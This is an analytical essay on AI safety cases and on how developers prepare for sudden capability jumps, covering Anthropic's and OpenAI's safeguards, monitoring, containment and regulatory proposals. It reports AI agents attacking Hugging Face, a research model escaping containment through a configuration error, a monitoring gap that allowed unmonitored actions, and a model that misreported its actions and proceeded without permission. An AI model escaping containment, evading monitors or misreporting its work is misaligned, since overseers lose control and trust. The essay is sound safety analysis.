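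A developer can also revise its case as evidence arrives, which makes it a *dynamic safety case*. Suppose there is a 28% chance that the finished model will be dangerous, and the halfway test raises an alarm for 60% of dangerous models and 5% of harmless ones. If the test raises an alarm, the chance of danger rises to 82%, and the developer should stop. The test is worth running, even though the chance of danger only halves, to 14%, if there is no alarm.

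After release, new evidence comes from users and attackers. Goemans and colleagues say every safety case needs a procedure for revising it and another for taking the model offline quickly, because nobody can write tests in advance for kinds of cyberattack that do not yet exist. Clymer and colleagues propose that outside auditors watch for evidence against the case and revoke approval as soon as they find it.

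Relying on updates to a safety case requires permanent staff, monitoring of how people use the model, and control over its weights. A developer that has published the weights no longer has that control, so its original case has to anticipate much more. Goemans and colleagues add that the approach could also fail because harm may happen faster than anyone can respond, or because companies have strong incentives not to shut down a successful product.

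### Safeguards before the threshold is confirmed

Anthropic used another approach in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with its level 3 safeguards already in place. It did so because it could no longer clearly rule out, as it had for earlier models, that the model had crossed the threshold for helping people make chemical or biological weapons. It had not established that the model had crossed that threshold.

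The burden of proof made this decision easier. According to the changelog in Anthropic's current policy, the company had in October 2024 stopped relying on tests specified in advance and begun requiring a positive case that each model was far enough from the thresholds. Under that rule, an ambiguous result counts against the model. If the company had needed proof of danger before acting, it could have released the model without the safeguards on the same result.

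Anthropic still promises to maintain or improve these protections, which include classifiers that screen conversations, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who find weaknesses, and security controls. The need for exemptions suggests that the classifiers also block some legitimate work. The protections are meant for chemical and biological weapons and would do little against a sudden gain in hacking ability. Earlier that May, Anthropic had also decided that its level 3 security standard need not stop sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that people trying to build such weapons were more likely to get unguarded access by jailbreaking the model than by stealing it.

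OpenAI faced a similar decision during training. Its framework requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the critical level, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. On 7 August 2026, the company determined that its upcoming model Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. It applied its strictest security requirements to all work involving Astra without waiting for confirmation. It also had recent evidence that its existing containment could fail, because its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July.

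Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's response included a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run remained on hold after that. Many Astra workloads also stopped until engineers could move them to more secure systems. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first, so the precautions presumably delayed some of the research meant to make the model safer.

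The new monitoring added an estimated 20% to the inference compute of the activity it covered. Classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was false. An agent that takes one action every ten seconds could take 360 actions in that hour.

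Both companies had ambiguous evidence before they acted. If a model jumped from clear inability to a dangerous level, the company would have no such warning, and the precautions might not be in place. A company can avoid this by applying them to every new model until it finishes testing, but it then pays for them even on the many training runs that produce no surprise.

### Safeguards that do not rely on inability

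A developer can also assume that the model is dangerous and argue that safeguards will prevent harm. In a control argument, the developer shows that the model and its users cannot get around measures such as monitoring and isolation. Shah and colleagues describe a similar case for models with dangerous capabilities, in which a red team attacks the safeguards. They would give the red team advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards, because real attackers may put in more effort. They add that researchers do not yet know how to convert the results into an estimate of overall risk.

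Control still depends partly on forecasts. The developer no longer claims that the model cannot hack a company, but it still claims that the model cannot defeat the safeguards. A large enough jump in hacking ability could make both claims false. The red team's advantages therefore work like a safety margin, and whether they are enough depends on how much stronger the next model is.

Isolation probably depends least on an accurate capability forecast. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes training the company's frontier models without live internet access, inside several layers of containment. To test the containment, teams of the company's strongest models try to break out. This is a demanding test, but those models may be weaker than the one in training.

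Isolation can also fail because of ordinary mistakes. In September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, separately found a flaw that could have let agents take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

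A trustworthiness argument would still hold after a jump in ability if the model reliably behaved as intended, because the model would not use its new skills to cause harm. But developers would have to show that its good behaviour continues in situations they cannot test, and that it is not waiting for a better opportunity to misbehave. Clymer and colleagues expect this to require fundamental research advances. A deference argument needs even more, because people would have to establish that an AI adviser was trustworthy before relying on its judgment of other systems.

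Behaviour is also hard to extrapolate from one model to the next. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because it did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* reports that the model was less honest about which actions it had taken and went ahead with tasks without asking the user for permission. OpenAI discovered this by testing the new model, and a safety case that relied on its predecessor's good behaviour would have been wrong.

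Anthropic expects the safety argument about sabotage by AI systems to change as the systems improve. At first, a developer might argue mainly that its models are incapable of sabotage. As that gets harder to show, it would add monitoring, internal restrictions and evidence that the models do not tend to deceive people. This is sensible if capabilities rise gradually, but after a jump the developer could lose its first argument before these additions were ready.

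### OpenAI's safety cases for training

OpenAI began to address this problem in September 2026, when it set out how a developer might make a safety case for training a new model. Zvi thought the proposal might not be enough, but that it would be a vast improvement if OpenAI fully carried it out.

OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models after the escape through the configuration error. It resumed on 1 October, after tightening security and blocking internet access. By November, it had introduced safety cases and required stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. A model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before its release to outsiders. OpenAI says these requirements slow its releases.

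Reviews between stages help guard against jumps because they assess a model that already exists. If training produces an unexpectedly capable model, OpenAI can keep it in the research stage while investigating. But the model is already on the company's systems during that stage, so the case for starting the training run has to show that containment would hold even if the capability forecast were badly wrong. The September escape happened during research, so the containment argument is the part of the case that most needs outside review.

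### Whether protection against jumps is affordable

Shah and colleagues argue that if progress were completely unpredictable, protecting adequately against every possible increase in capability would be "economically infeasible". A company could respond to some surprises with emergency efforts, but they consider this too expensive as a general strategy.

The burden of protecting against a jump is a good reason to want approximate continuity to be true, but it does not make a jump less likely. Shah and colleagues support the assumption separately, with historical base rates and studies of scaling. They also admit that they cannot entirely rule out a sudden improvement from a new training technique, and say they would have to fundamentally reconsider their approach after a large enough change in how developers build AI.

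One critic, in *Google Lays Out Its Safety Plans*, accepts that a company can plan mostly for gradual progress but does not consider continuity "a safe assumption". The critic writes that GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 already looked like fairly discontinuous jumps from the outside. Even if capability rises gradually, a model's behaviour may change abruptly once a new strategy starts to work. The critic also finds it unclear how large, frequent or general surprises would have to be before Google considered the assumption broken.

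The critic wants Google DeepMind to have a plan ready in case an experiment suddenly produces a far more capable model, but does not ask for full protection against every jump. The plan should specify who can raise the alarm, when they must do so, and what happens next. The company would need to commit to it in advance, because time would be short and the pressure not to act would be strong. Such a plan costs far less than safeguards against an arbitrarily powerful system, so the affordability argument does not count against it.

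More expensive precautions can also be worthwhile. Suppose a developer could spend $50 million on stronger containment for a training run. If this removed a 1% chance of $5 billion in damage, it would break even on average. But most of the damage would fall on other people, so the precaution could look like a bad investment to the developer even if it were worthwhile for society.

Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators make this choice instead of the company. Regulators would require developers to publish and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, and would halt development of high-risk systems unless independent experts judged that the assumptions very probably hold. The developer in the sample case, which is 80% confident in its steepness assumption, would probably have to stop. Since Barnett and Thiergart think nobody can currently justify several of these assumptions,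 their rule might halt most frontier training. That would protect people from a failed forecast, but it would also deprive them of the very large benefits that new models would have brought.

Anthropic's policy depends much more on what competitors do. If its models could automate or greatly speed up AI research, the company would delay development until it had a strong argument that it had contained catastrophic risk, but only while it had a significant lead. If all competitors with comparable models had strong safety measures, it would also delay development to match those measures. It doesn't commit to delaying in a close race against less careful companies, though it says it might pause anyway.

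How much a company loses by being cautious therefore depends partly on whether its competitors are cautious too. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), by OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, calls for mandatory national safety requirements based on capabilities. If these included a pause after an unexpected test result, a company that paused would have less reason to fear losing its place to a domestic competitor that ignored the same warning, though preparing for every conceivable jump would still be impractical.
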